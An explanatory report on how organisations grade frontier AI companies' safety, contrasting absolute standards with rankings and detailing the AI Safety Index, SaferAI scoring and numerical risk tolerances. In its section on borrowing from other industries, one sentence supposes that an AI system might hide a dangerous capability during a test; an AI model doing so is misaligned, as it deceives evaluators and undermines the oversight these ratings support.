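# Absolute Standards and Relative Rankings in Grading the Safety of AI Companies

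## What is the difference between grading against a standard and grading on a curve?

Several organisations publish safety grades for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models or ones close to them. The Future of Life Institute, an independent non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, asks a panel of outside experts to give the companies letter grades. SaferAI, a non-profit that researches AI risk management, gives percentage scores to the companies' safety frameworks, which are their published policies on how they identify, assess and limit severe risks from their models. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga and colleagues, 2024), these policies cover, among other things, how a company gathers evidence about what a model can do and which safety measures would be adequate at a given level of capability.

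A company's rank and its letter grade can give opposite impressions of its safety. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, Anthropic ranked first among nine companies with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic ranked first "but received only a C+ overall". The rank compares Anthropic with the other eight companies, while the grade is supposed to compare it with a requirement. The Future of Life Institute wrote that even the strongest performers were far from meeting "adequate safety expectations".

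### Where the distinction comes from

Researchers in education worked out the difference in the early 1960s. During the Second World War, the psychologist Robert Glaser had tested trainee bomber crews, as was usual then, by comparing each trainee's score with those of earlier trainees, the "norm group". The military had limited places to fill, and the comparison picked out the highest scorers. Glaser later took up programmed instruction, in which students must complete each small step correctly before going on to the next. As James Popham recounted in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), nearly every student taught this way scored high, which made comparing them with one another pointless. Even the lowest-scoring student in such a class might have mastered the subject.

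In 1963, Glaser published a paper in *American Psychologist* that named two ways of reading a score. Criterion-referenced measures depend on "an absolute standard of quality", while norm-referenced measures depend on "a relative standard" (quoted in Fulcher and Svalberg, 2013, *Limited aspects of reality*). In 1962, Glaser and Klaus had used the example of a machinist. An employer can class a machinist as an apprentice, a journeyman or a master by listing the tasks that a person at each level must be able to do. They described the resulting measure of competence as "independent of the performance of others".

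Absolute grading measures an AI company's performance against a fixed requirement, regardless of how other companies perform. In relative grading, commonly called "grading on a curve," a company's grade depends on how the other rated companies perform.

Popham illustrates the difference with a spelling test drawn from a list of 250 hard words. On an absolute reading, a pupil who gets 90 percent right has mastered about 90 percent of the list. On a relative reading, the same pupil might stand at the 30th, the 78th or the 98th percentile, depending on how well the comparison group spelled. Because the test is the same in both readings, Popham insists that people should apply the labels "absolute" and "relative" to interpretations of scores and never to tests. This distinction also matters when reading any published table of company grades.

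Fulcher and Svalberg argue that "criterion" originally meant real performance in some activity and did not include a pass mark. Popham finds Glaser's paper ambiguous, since Glaser used the word both for a body of skill and for a desired level of it. A rater of companies likewise has two separate jobs: to describe what good risk management consists of, and to decide how much of it is enough. The adequacy line is the score at or above which a rater would call a company's risk management sufficient.

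In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%. That is an absolute score, because by design it would have been 34% even if the other eleven companies had published nothing. The score describes a company's performance, but someone still has to decide what score counts as adequate, which is hard when experts disagree about the threshold.

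### Relative grades, and a company's own past

The simplest relative grade is a rank, such as first, second or last. A percentile is the share of a comparison group that scored lower. In the example from New Learning Online's *Popham on the Types of Test*, a pupil at the 90th percentile has outscored 90 percent of that group. With nine companies, a percentile adds little information beyond a rank.

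Grading on a curve, in the strict sense, means using a fixed quota. The grader decides in advance how many As, Cs and Fs to give and assigns them in order of rank, so someone must fail however good the class is.

A best-in-class grade measures each company against the leader. Stelling and colleagues use a refined version, the peer ceiling, which is the score a company would get if it matched the best-rated company on every criterion. The peer ceiling was 54%. Anthropic scored 34% of the ideal, which looks much better when expressed as about 63% of the peer ceiling. The peer ceiling shows what companies have already been willing to write down, but it depends on the companies themselves and would fall if the only company with a strong commitment on some criterion withdrew it.

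A company can also be graded against its own past, which is neither grading against a standard nor grading on a curve. A self-referenced grade records whether a company has improved or slipped since the last assessment, without regard to its rivals or to any requirement. This grade and the company's rank can move in opposite directions. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, Alibaba Cloud scored 0.98 and came last of eight. In July 2026 it scored 0.87 and came sixth of nine. Its rank rose even though its score fell, because xAI and DeepSeek fell further and Mistral entered the list at the bottom.

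Scores are comparable over time only to the extent that the grading method stays the same. Between those two editions, the institute added two indicators and one panel member, so a change of a tenth of a point may be partly due to the change in method.

### Three invented firms

Suppose a rater scores three firms out of 100 and sets the adequacy line at 70. Alder scores 20, Birch 30 and Cedar 34. Suppose also that, when grading on a curve, the rater gives an A to the highest scorer, an F to the lowest and a C to any firm in between.

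| Method | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 20 | 30 | 34 |
| Absolute (line at 70) | Inadequate, 50 short | Inadequate, 40 short | Inadequate, 36 short |
| Rank | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Percentile (share of rated firms scoring lower) | 0 | 33 | 67 |
| Fixed quota | F | C | A |
| Best in class (share of top score) | 59% | 88% | 100% |

Cedar gets an A on the curve with less than half the points it would need to be adequate. Birch, at 88%, looks nearly as good as the leader, which is also correct because the leader is itself low on the scale.

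The methods differ most when the scores or the group of firms changes. The next table shows how Alder, the weakest firm, fares under three separate changes from the starting position: every firm gains 10 points, every firm loses 10 points, or a fourth firm, Dogwood, joins with a score of 10.

| Alder's result | Start | All gain 10 | All lose 10 | Dogwood joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall from 70 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 50 |
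| Rank | 3rd of 3 | 3rd of 3 | 3rd of 3 | 3rd of 4 |
| Percentile | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Fixed quota | F | F | F | C |
| Best in class | 59% | 68% | 42% | 59% |
| Against its own past | No earlier score | Up 10 | Down 10 | No change |

When the whole industry improves or deteriorates together, rank, percentile and quota grade do not change, so a reader who followed only the league table would miss a general decline. By contrast, when Dogwood arrives, Alder climbs from an F to a C and from the bottom of the percentile scale to the 25th percentile, even though it has done nothing. The best-in-class figure rises when all firms gain 10 points, although Alder is still 14 points behind Cedar, because the same gap is a smaller share of a larger number.

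An absolute grade also fails to show some changes if the rater publishes only the verdict. All three firms are inadequate at the start, after the gain and after the loss, so readers can see movement only if the rater also publishes how far each firm is from the standard.

If the firms keep gaining 10 points a round, they will score 70, 80 and 84 after five rounds, and all three will be adequate. Their ranking will be the same as on the first day, so the quota will still give Alder an F. Fulcher and Svalberg see this as a difference in philosophy, since everyone can in principle succeed under an absolute standard.

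### Scores produce a ranking, but a ranking does not produce scores

Sorting the three scores gives the order Cedar, Birch, Alder, but the scores can't be recovered from that order alone, because 34, 30 and 20 give the same order as 95, 90 and 80.

A firm's rank is one plus the number of firms with a higher score. A firm is adequate if its own score is at or above the adequacy line, whatever the other firms score. Rank is calculated without that line, so even a careful ranking can't show whether any firm is adequate.

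Best-in-class percentages have the same defect as ranks, though they look more informative. Scores of 50, 75 and 85 would give Alder, Birch and Cedar the same percentages as in the first table (59, 88 and 100), but two of the three firms would be adequate, whereas none is under the original scores.

FairTest's *Criterion- and Standards- Referenced Tests* describes a state that adapts a single test to compare students both with a standard and with other students. The state could report that 35 percent of its students were proficient by its own standard and that 60 percent were above the national average. Both statements could be accurate, but an official who wanted to reassure parents could report only the second.

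A ranking can support a conclusion about adequacy if it is combined with an absolute judgement from outside the ranking. If an inspector has established that Birch is adequate, then Cedar, which scored higher on the same scale, must be adequate too. Without the inspector's finding, the ranking would show only that Cedar scored higher than Birch.

Rankings derived from absolute scores can also mislead, because they hide the size of the gaps between companies. In July 2026, Z.ai ranked fifth with 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud sixth with 0.87. A difference of 0.01 in an average of expert opinions is weak evidence that one company is safer than the other.

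### When graders see every company at once

A rater who intends to grade companies against an absolute standard may still grade them partly against each other. The Future of Life Institute states that its grading sheets contained scales based on "absolute performance standards rather than relative rankings". It also gave every panellist the complete evidence, with the nine companies in adjacent columns. It supplied summaries of relevant laws as background and told panellists that these did not prescribe grading thresholds. Panellists chose their own weights for the indicators within each domain.

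Under these conditions, graders could start grading on a curve without intending to. A panellist has to decide what a B looks like. If one column holds several dense paragraphs on biological-weapons testing and another holds only the words "Not Mentioned", the panellist may start to see the full column as good work and use it as the model for a B, whether or not the testing meets the written standard. In the invented example, Dogwood's arrival left Alder's score at 20. If graders drifted in this way, a very weak newcomer could raise Alder's score, and the supposedly absolute grade would depend on which other companies were graded.

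The institute sometimes describes companies by comparison, crediting Anthropic with a "comparatively detailed safety framework" and calling Z.ai "more transparent than its Chinese peers". This is weak evidence of grading on a curve, since a writer may use comparison to describe a grade that a panellist reached by applying the standard. The grades also don't fit a strict curve. A quota would have put an A at the top of every domain, but the highest grade for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling extremely capable future systems, was a D+. Panellists evidently judged the leading companies against something other than the rest of the group. It is harder to know whether the difference between a D+ and a D- further down came from applying the standard or from comparing the companies. A rating organisation could find out by showing some graders one company's evidence at a time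 and comparing their grades with those of graders who saw the full table.

Comparison has a place in building an absolute standard. Fulcher and Svalberg give the example of air traffic controllers, where test designers may study successful, borderline and weak performers to define minimum competence, then judge each candidate against that minimum rather than against other candidates. This is difficult with AI companies because there is no agreed example of an adequate one. One way around this is to borrow criteria from older high-risk industries, as SaferAI does.

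### Which grade suits which reader

A regulator who must decide whether a company meets its obligations needs an absolute grade, because a company can rank first of nine and still not comply. Stelling and colleagues expect regulators to use assessments to check frameworks against legal requirements and to find gaps that call for new rules. Relative grades can still help a regulator with a small staff decide whom to inspect first, and a company's own record can reveal commitments that it has quietly weakened.

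If a business has already decided to buy an AI service, it can compare the companies on its shortlist to find the best one. If failure would be serious enough that buying nothing is a real option, it also needs to know whether any supplier is good enough, which the comparison cannot show. Even an absolute company grade has limits here. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the index's scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

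The right grade for a job seeker depends on the decision they still have to make. An engineer with offers from Birch and Cedar can reasonably compare the two. An engineer deciding whether to work for any frontier developer at all needs to know how far each firm is from the adequacy line. Someone who hopes to improve a company from the inside may care most about whether its score has been rising or falling.

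## How do today's ratings of AI companies arrive at their scores?

The AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings are both meant to measure companies against a standard. For the index, experts read a large file of evidence, decide individually which facts matter most, and give letter grades. SaferAI's researchers instead score 65 narrow criteria and combine the results using published weights.

### From evidence to letter grade in the AI Safety Index

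The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is the fourth and latest edition of the index. The institute publishes the index twice a year, and the most recent winter edition came out in December 2025.

The institute's staff first selected 37 indicators. Each indicator covers one aspect of a company's conduct, such as whether it pays outsiders who find safety flaws in its models. The indicators fall into six domains of unequal size, and each domain makes up one sixth of the overall score.

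| Domain | What it covers | Indicators | Share of overall score per indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | Tests of the current flagship model for dangerous capabilities | 6 | 2.8% |
| Current Harms | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | 9 | 1.9% |
| Safety Frameworks | The published policy on severe risks | 4 | 4.2% |
| Existential Safety | Plans and research for controlling far more capable systems | 4 | 4.2% |
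| Governance and Accountability | Legal structure and protection of whistleblowers | 4 | 4.2% |
| Information Sharing | Disclosure, voluntary pledges and lobbying | 10 | 1.7% |

The last column assumes that a reviewer weights all the indicators within a domain equally. Even then, some subjects would influence the overall score far more than others. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, which would account for 12.5% of the overall score. The indicator for dangerous-capability testing, which records whether a company checks its models for skills such as helping to make biological weapons, would account for 2.8%.

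Staff then chose the companies by consulting the 11 April 2026 rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, and checking which companies were still investing in frontier systems. They also made sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one company. DeepSeek stayed in for one more edition even though none of its models was in the top ten at the time.

Most of the evidence comes from documents that the companies published, supplemented by news reports and benchmark results. The institute also e-mailed the companies a survey of 35 questions, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. One of the ten information-sharing indicators records whether a company replied, so a company that ignores the survey can lose points on that indicator and wherever its answers would have filled a gap. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims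 independently and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

On 3 June 2026 the institute sent the evidence to seven reviewers, a mix of machine-learning professors and governance specialists. They graded only the domains within their expertise, so some domain grades may come from fewer than seven people. Each reviewer gives a company one letter grade per domain and does not grade the indicators separately.

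The institute converts the letter grades to numbers and averages them. If three reviewers gave a company a B (3.0), a C+ (2.3) and a C (2.0) in one domain, its domain score would be 2.43. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

Reviewers set their own weights within a domain, so two who agree on every fact about a company can still grade it differently. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a reader can't tell whether a C came from seven similar opinions or from a split panel. In its list of limitations, the institute acknowledged an "inherent tension" between expert discretion and consistent grading.

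### Results for the nine companies

The December figures in the table below come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Score, December 2025 | Risk Assessment, July | Safety Frameworks, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.31 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 2.08 | C+ | C |
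| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 1.12 | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.98 | F | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.17 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 1.02 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not rated | F | F |

Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta improved. The institute reports OpenAI's grade inconsistently, as a C in the results table and a C+ in the accompanying text. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+.

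Averaging the published domain letters gives lower numbers than the overall scores. Anthropic's six letters average 2.55, but its published overall score is 2.66, apparently because the institute rounds down when it converts domain scores to letters.

The choice of domains also affects the grades. Without its D+ in existential safety, Anthropic's average would rise to about 2.9, a B-. The institute highlights existential safety because it considers planning for existential risk a pressing need, and it notes that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address it. Another rater could reasonably leave the domain out and publish a higher grade based on the same evidence.

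### Are the index's grades absolute?

The institute says it grades by absolute standards, and it does in the sense that no quota fixes how many companies can get a given grade. But the standard is loosely worded, so reviewers can apply it differently from one another and from one edition to the next.

The grading scale for Risk Assessment defines each grade without mentioning other companies. An A requires "comprehensive, state-of-the-art evaluations" with strong validity, reproducibility and independent review, and "no serious harm potential". A B means robust assessments with limited external review, a C means partial assessments with little external input, and a D means fragmented assessments with no external review. An F means "no credible assessment" and serious harm that the company has not controlled.

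The phrase "state-of-the-art" nevertheless makes the standard depend on what the rest of the industry does. The state of the art in testing is whatever the best testers currently do, and many of them work for the companies being graded. An A would become harder to get if those companies developed better tests, and a reviewer might come to accept less if they all cut back on testing.

The scale also combines the quality of a company's testing with the danger that remains. Suppose a company tests a model thoroughly, invites outsiders to check the work, and finds that the model could cause serious harm. The company meets the first half of the description of an A but not the second, and the wording doesn't settle what grade it should get.

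#### How well the grades fit the scale

The July grades for Risk Assessment match the written scale reasonably well. The evidence sheets record no dangerous-capability tests, outside testing or bug bounties for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral, and all three got an F. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published detailed test results and worked with outside testers, and each got a C+. An A was ruled out on the plain wording of the scale, because the sheets record "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies under independent review of their own safety evaluations.

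The change in grades since December is further evidence that they are not set on a curve. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a B for Risk Assessment. In July, both got a C+, although they were still among the leaders and the domain had the same six indicators. On a curve, the leaders would have kept their grade even if their work had got worse.

One possible reason for Anthropic's fall is that the domain covers only a company's current flagship model. Anthropic ran human uplift trials for Claude Opus 4.6. These are controlled experiments that measure how much a model improves people's ability to do dangerous tasks. Anthropic did not run them for Claude Opus 4.7, which the panel graded in July. But the panel had also gained a member since December, so changes at the companies may not explain the whole drop.

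#### Precise rules that do not bind the graders

The most exact requirements in the grading sheets are in the summaries of laws and codes, which the institute supplied only as background. For example, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI normally requires companies to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other.

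Two reviewers who checked a company against rules like these could reach much the same answer. The institute instead encouraged reviewers to apply their own judgement and to treat the legal summary as one reference point among several. There is a good case for this, since some of the laws are not yet in force, the companies operate under different legal systems, and a company could obey every law while falling far short of what an expert would call safe. But reviewers have only one line of description for each letter grade, and they may disagree about what makes an assessment "robust" or "partial".

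Reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing evidence in the governance domain. Some found "not much to evaluate" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reports of whistleblowers or retaliation at these companies. Missing evidence could count as a failure to show good practice or as a clean record, and a company's grade can depend on which interpretation a reviewer chooses.

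National law may also affect the grades. The institute wrote that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, none of which has published a safety framework, largely reflect "the Chinese regulatory environment". A company in another country with the same internal practices might therefore get a different grade. The grade would then depend on more than what the company has done, although this would not be grading on a curve.

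#### What reviewers compared the companies with

The reviewers' published remarks use several points of comparison. Two reviewers compared OpenAI with its rivals, singling it out for the broadest coverage of risks. One reviewer compared Alibaba Cloud with their own expectations, judging its benchmark results "stronger than expected". Expectations are arguably a worse point of comparison than peers, since a company with a poor reputation can exceed them more easily.

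In other remarks, reviewers apply a fixed standard. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, and another called Anthropic's plan for avoiding a loss of control "sensible but entirely inadequate". Reviewers also stressed that a model that passes the safety benchmarks has shown only "basic functionality". The institute selected these remarks from the reviewers' comments, so we can't tell from them how often the panel as a whole compared companies with each other.

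### How SaferAI builds its percentages

Stelling and colleagues scored only the companies' published safety frameworks. In 2024, SaferAI had also counted other public documents, such as research papers and model cards (the documentation released with a model). The researchers left these out because large companies publish more of them, and because a research paper may describe a single experiment, while a framework is a continuing commitment.

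The 65 criteria fall into four dimensions that each count for 25% of the overall score:

- Risk identification covers how a company finds known and unknown risks and works out how they could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show that a model had gone past that limit.
- Risk treatment covers safeguards, including protection against theft of the model and monitoring after release.
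- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the results.

For each criterion, a company can score 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. It scores 0% if its framework does not mention the subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgement and 25% for a partial treatment with few details. It scores 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, 75% if the gaps are minor, 90% for comprehensive detail and 100% for meeting the criterion "to the highest possible standard". The steps are smaller at the ends because the researchers thought it especially important to distinguish a brief mention from no mention.

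Scores depend on how firmly a company words its commitments and how much detail it gives. A company that writes "we may consider" pausing development scores lower than one that writes "we will". In the scores for an executive risk officer, a senior manager responsible for risk, Anthropic got 75% for documenting a similar role in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft got 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it, and the median score was 0%.

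#### A worked example

A July 2025 score sheet from the Future of Life Institute uses the same criterion numbers as SaferAI and shows how the risk governance score is calculated. Decision-making counts for 25% of that score. Audit, oversight, and advice and challenge count for 20% each, culture for 10%, and transparency for 5%.

Anthropic scored 44% for decision-making, the average of four equally weighted criteria: 25% for naming people responsible for each risk, 0% for a management risk committee, 75% for rules on whether to go ahead with a model and 75% for procedures for escalating incidents. Its other risk governance scores were 35% for advice and challenge, 50% for audit, 50% for oversight, 63% for culture and 72% for transparency. The weighted average of all six scores is 48%. Since risk governance is a quarter of the total, this adds 12 percentage points to Anthropic's overall score.

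Under these weights, any single criterion also has little effect on a company's overall score. On that sheet, the executive risk officer counts for about 0.8%, so a company that had no such officer and then put a perfect arrangement in place would gain less than one point. Outsiders can't do this calculation for the AI Safety Index because each reviewer's weights are private.

#### Results

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
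|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
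| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

The median score is 18%, and no company reaches 50% in any dimension. G42 ranks third, but the researchers disclosed a conflict of interest, since SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. A company advised by its rater will probably score well, though the advice may also have improved the framework.

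SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so the scores above predate that update. Anthropic's 34% is for its May 2025 framework. It released a new version in February 2026, after the assessment closed. The institute's reviewers graded Anthropic after that change, and one wrote that the company's retreat on its framework had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

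#### What full marks would mean

A framework that scores 100% would meet every criterion to the highest possible standard. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria an "aspirational benchmark" and did not base them on what AI companies do now or could easily do. A company that scores below 100% might therefore still be managing its risks adequately.

Even a perfect score would not prove that a company was safe. The researchers checked whether a framework contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was well designed. A company could score well for defining a precise danger threshold even if the threshold was too high to be useful. It could also break its commitments. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. A company with careful internal practices but a thin public document would score lower than it deserved.

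The formula for a company's percentage does not use its rivals' scores, but the scoring process did involve some comparison. Two researchers reviewed all the scores for consistency across companies, and when a company revised its framework, the team rescored it and looked again at the others. These checks help to ensure that the same wording gets the same score for every company, but they carry some of the same risk of drift as showing the index's graders every company at once. Outsiders can look for such drift because SaferAI published the quotation and reasoning behind each of its 780 scores.

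### Other raters, and what they share

AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluates how leading companies work to avert catastrophic risks. It gives percentage scores based on a wider range of evidence than SaferAI's, including research output and model cards. Stein-Perlman last updated it in September 2025.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers published in October 2023 and again in May 2024, measures how much companies disclose about their models. A company with weak safeguards could still score well by describing them in full. The index is therefore a poor substitute for a safety grade, but it shows how much evidence other raters have to work with.

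*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* proposes judging frameworks on seven criteria, with 21 indicators, and grading each criterion from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). The paper offers the rubric for others to use and does not apply it to any company.

The raters also borrow from each other. The Future of Life Institute takes indicators and evidence for its Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI, though its own panel does the grading. It uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research, with later research added, for its Existential Safety domain and Stanford's safety benchmarks for Current Harms. When the institute and SaferAI both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent studies would be.

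| Rater | What the rater examines | Reference point for full marks | Effect of other companies on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Conduct in six domains | In Risk Assessment, state-of-the-art testing, independent review and no serious harm potential | None by formula, but the state of the art can move |
| Stelling and colleagues, overall score | Written safety frameworks | The highest possible standard on 65 criteria | None by formula |
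| Stelling and colleagues, peer ceiling | The same frameworks | Best score by any company on each criterion | Complete |

### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

Five companies appear in both the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's study: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The two raters put them in the same order except for Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI scored Meta slightly higher, at 21% to Google DeepMind's 20%, while the institute scored Google DeepMind well above Meta in July, at 2.01 to 1.32. AI Lab Watch reported a wider gap, with Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%.

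Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each rater examined. They themselves looked only at written commitments. Meta's framework describes in more detail than Google DeepMind's how its models could lead to catastrophe and how the company will monitor them after release. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two raters also gave credit for things outside the framework, such as safety research.

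This explanation is mostly right, but it doesn't account for the institute's Safety Frameworks grades. That domain also concerns written policies and uses SaferAI's own indicators, yet Google DeepMind scored higher than Meta there too in July, with a C against a C-. Since the evidence and indicators overlap so heavily, the remaining difference probably comes from how the graders weighed them or from revisions to the frameworks between the two assessments.

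Changing the weights alone could reverse the order of Meta and Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings. Meta scores higher on three of the four dimensions, but Google DeepMind scores seven points higher on risk treatment. If risk treatment counted for 40% of the score instead of 25%, and the other dimensions for 20% each, Google DeepMind would have 21.8% and Meta 21.0%. A reviewer who cares more about safeguards than about risk documentation could easily choose such weights.

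SaferAI's one-point gap is also too small to mean much. Under the weights on the July 2025 sheet, raising a company from 25% to 75% on one decision-making criterion would add about 0.8 points to its overall score. The researchers accept that reasonable evaluators might disagree about where a passage falls on the scale.

So the two raters nearly agree on frameworks. The gap between a C and a C- is the smallest between these two companies in any of the Future of Life Institute's six domains, and it has narrowed since December, when Google DeepMind had a C+ and Meta a D+. Google DeepMind's overall lead comes mainly from the other domains. In July it had a C+ to Meta's D+ for risk assessment, a C to Meta's D- for current harms and a B- to Meta's D+ for information sharing. A reader can treat the two companies' written policies as roughly level, but has reason to rate Google DeepMind's record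 on model testing and product harms above Meta's.

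## How can adequate risk management be defined when experts disagree?

The raters call AI companies inadequate without specifying what score would be adequate. The Future of Life Institute did not tie adequacy to a particular letter grade. Stelling and colleagues wrote that a low score means a framework "likely describes inadequate risk management", but they did not say below what percentage a score counts as low.

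A rater could define adequate risk management by borrowing a standard from older dangerous industries, setting a numerical limit on risk, relying on the law, asking experts, or judging whether a company's effort matches what is at stake.

### Practice in other dangerous industries

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) adapted risk management methods from older industries for AI companies. Most of them work at SaferAI, which took its 65 criteria from the framework.

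Probabilistic risk assessment, borrowed from nuclear power and aviation, combines two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and follows what could happen next. A fault tree starts with a disaster and works backwards through the failures that could cause it. Once engineers have estimated how likely each step is, they can calculate how likely the disaster is. For an AI company, one step might be a criminal group using a model to find a flaw in a firm's software.

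Stelling and colleagues also name finance as a source. Its influence is clearest in the framework's governance rules, which require three things that large banks usually have: a named owner for each risk, a board that oversees senior managers' decisions about risk, and auditors independent enough to challenge them.

Stelling and colleagues make the best argument for this approach, which is that regulators, investors and civil society may expect AI companies to provide the same kind of assurance as other high-risk industries do.

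But AI differs from nuclear power and aviation. Engineers in those industries improved safety by studying accidents, whereas some AI accidents could be irreversible. They also have long records of how often pumps and engines fail, but nobody has such records for the misuse of a new model. An AI system might also hide a dangerous capability during a test. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most existing standards for managing AI risk address systems built for a single purpose.

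Borrowed criteria also don't show how much risk management is adequate. SaferAI chose its "aspirational benchmark" to expose gaps, and the benchmark doesn't set a minimum for adequacy. One criterion is whether a company has stated the maximum risk it will accept, measured for example in deaths from biological weapons or economic damage from cyberattacks. A company could score well on this criterion by announcing that it will accept a very high risk.

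### A numerical risk tolerance

A risk tolerance is the maximum risk, in probability and severity of harm, that a company or society will accept. Campos and colleagues prefer to express it as probability multiplied by severity over a given period, such as a yearly limit on expected economic damage. Where severity is hard to measure, they propose describing a harmful event and limiting its probability. Their example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

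Other industries have much stricter limits. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, where a catastrophic failure is one that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely. Under the safety goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from all other accidents.

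#### What the aviation limit would mean for an AI company

An aircraft that flew without stopping would log 8,760 hours a year, so the aviation limit would allow it about a 1 in 114,000 chance of catastrophic failure each year. If a regulator treated a company's flagship model as one such aircraft, the company would have to show that the model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe was below 1 in 114,000. The 10% in the example from Campos and colleagues is more than 11,000 times as high.

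An AI catastrophe could also be much larger than a plane crash. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* defines a risk as catastrophic if it could cause at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in costs, a threshold it acknowledges is somewhat arbitrary. If a crash kills 200 people, 10,000 deaths is 50 times as many, so the regulator would have to lower the limit to about 1 in 5.7 million a year to keep expected deaths the same.

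The answer changes if the regulator counts hours of use instead. Suppose people use a model for a combined ten million hours a day, or 3.65 billion hours a year. A limit of one catastrophe per billion hours would then allow three or four every year. A regulator who copies a number from aviation also has to decide what in AI corresponds to a flight hour.

#### Why write down a number at all?

Two experts may disagree about releasing a model because one thinks a disaster is more likely, or because both put the chance at 5% but only one finds that acceptable. A written risk tolerance makes it possible to tell which disagreement they are having. Evidence can help only with the disagreement about likelihood.

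Companies already accept some level of risk whenever they decide their safeguards are good enough. Campos and colleagues argue that outsiders usually can't tell what that level is. All twelve companies that SaferAI assessed scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

The drawback of a numerical limit is false precision. Nobody could show today that a model meets a limit of 1 in 114,000, because the calculation would rest on guesses about who might misuse the model and how often. A company could also adjust its guesses until the estimated risk fell below the limit. The estimate is still useful if the company publishes its assumptions, since critics can then dispute them individually.

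Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process. Until that happens, in their view, companies should set their own, consult the public and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. A private rater can propose a tolerance but has no mandate to decide how much danger the public should accept.

### The law

Law has the advantage that elected legislatures make it and authorities can enforce it. But the four instruments that the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers as background mostly cover what companies must document, disclose and have checked, and contain little about how safe a model must be.

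| Instrument | Main duty | Does it set a level of safety? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable | Partly, but the company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | No general level in the amended act |
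| Illinois, SB 315 | Hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 | An audit duty alone does not set one |

The EU code comes closest to setting a level of safety. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory has to decide in advance how much systemic risk it will accept and explain why. Because each company sets its own limit, the level of safety depends heavily on how hard the AI Office challenges that limit.

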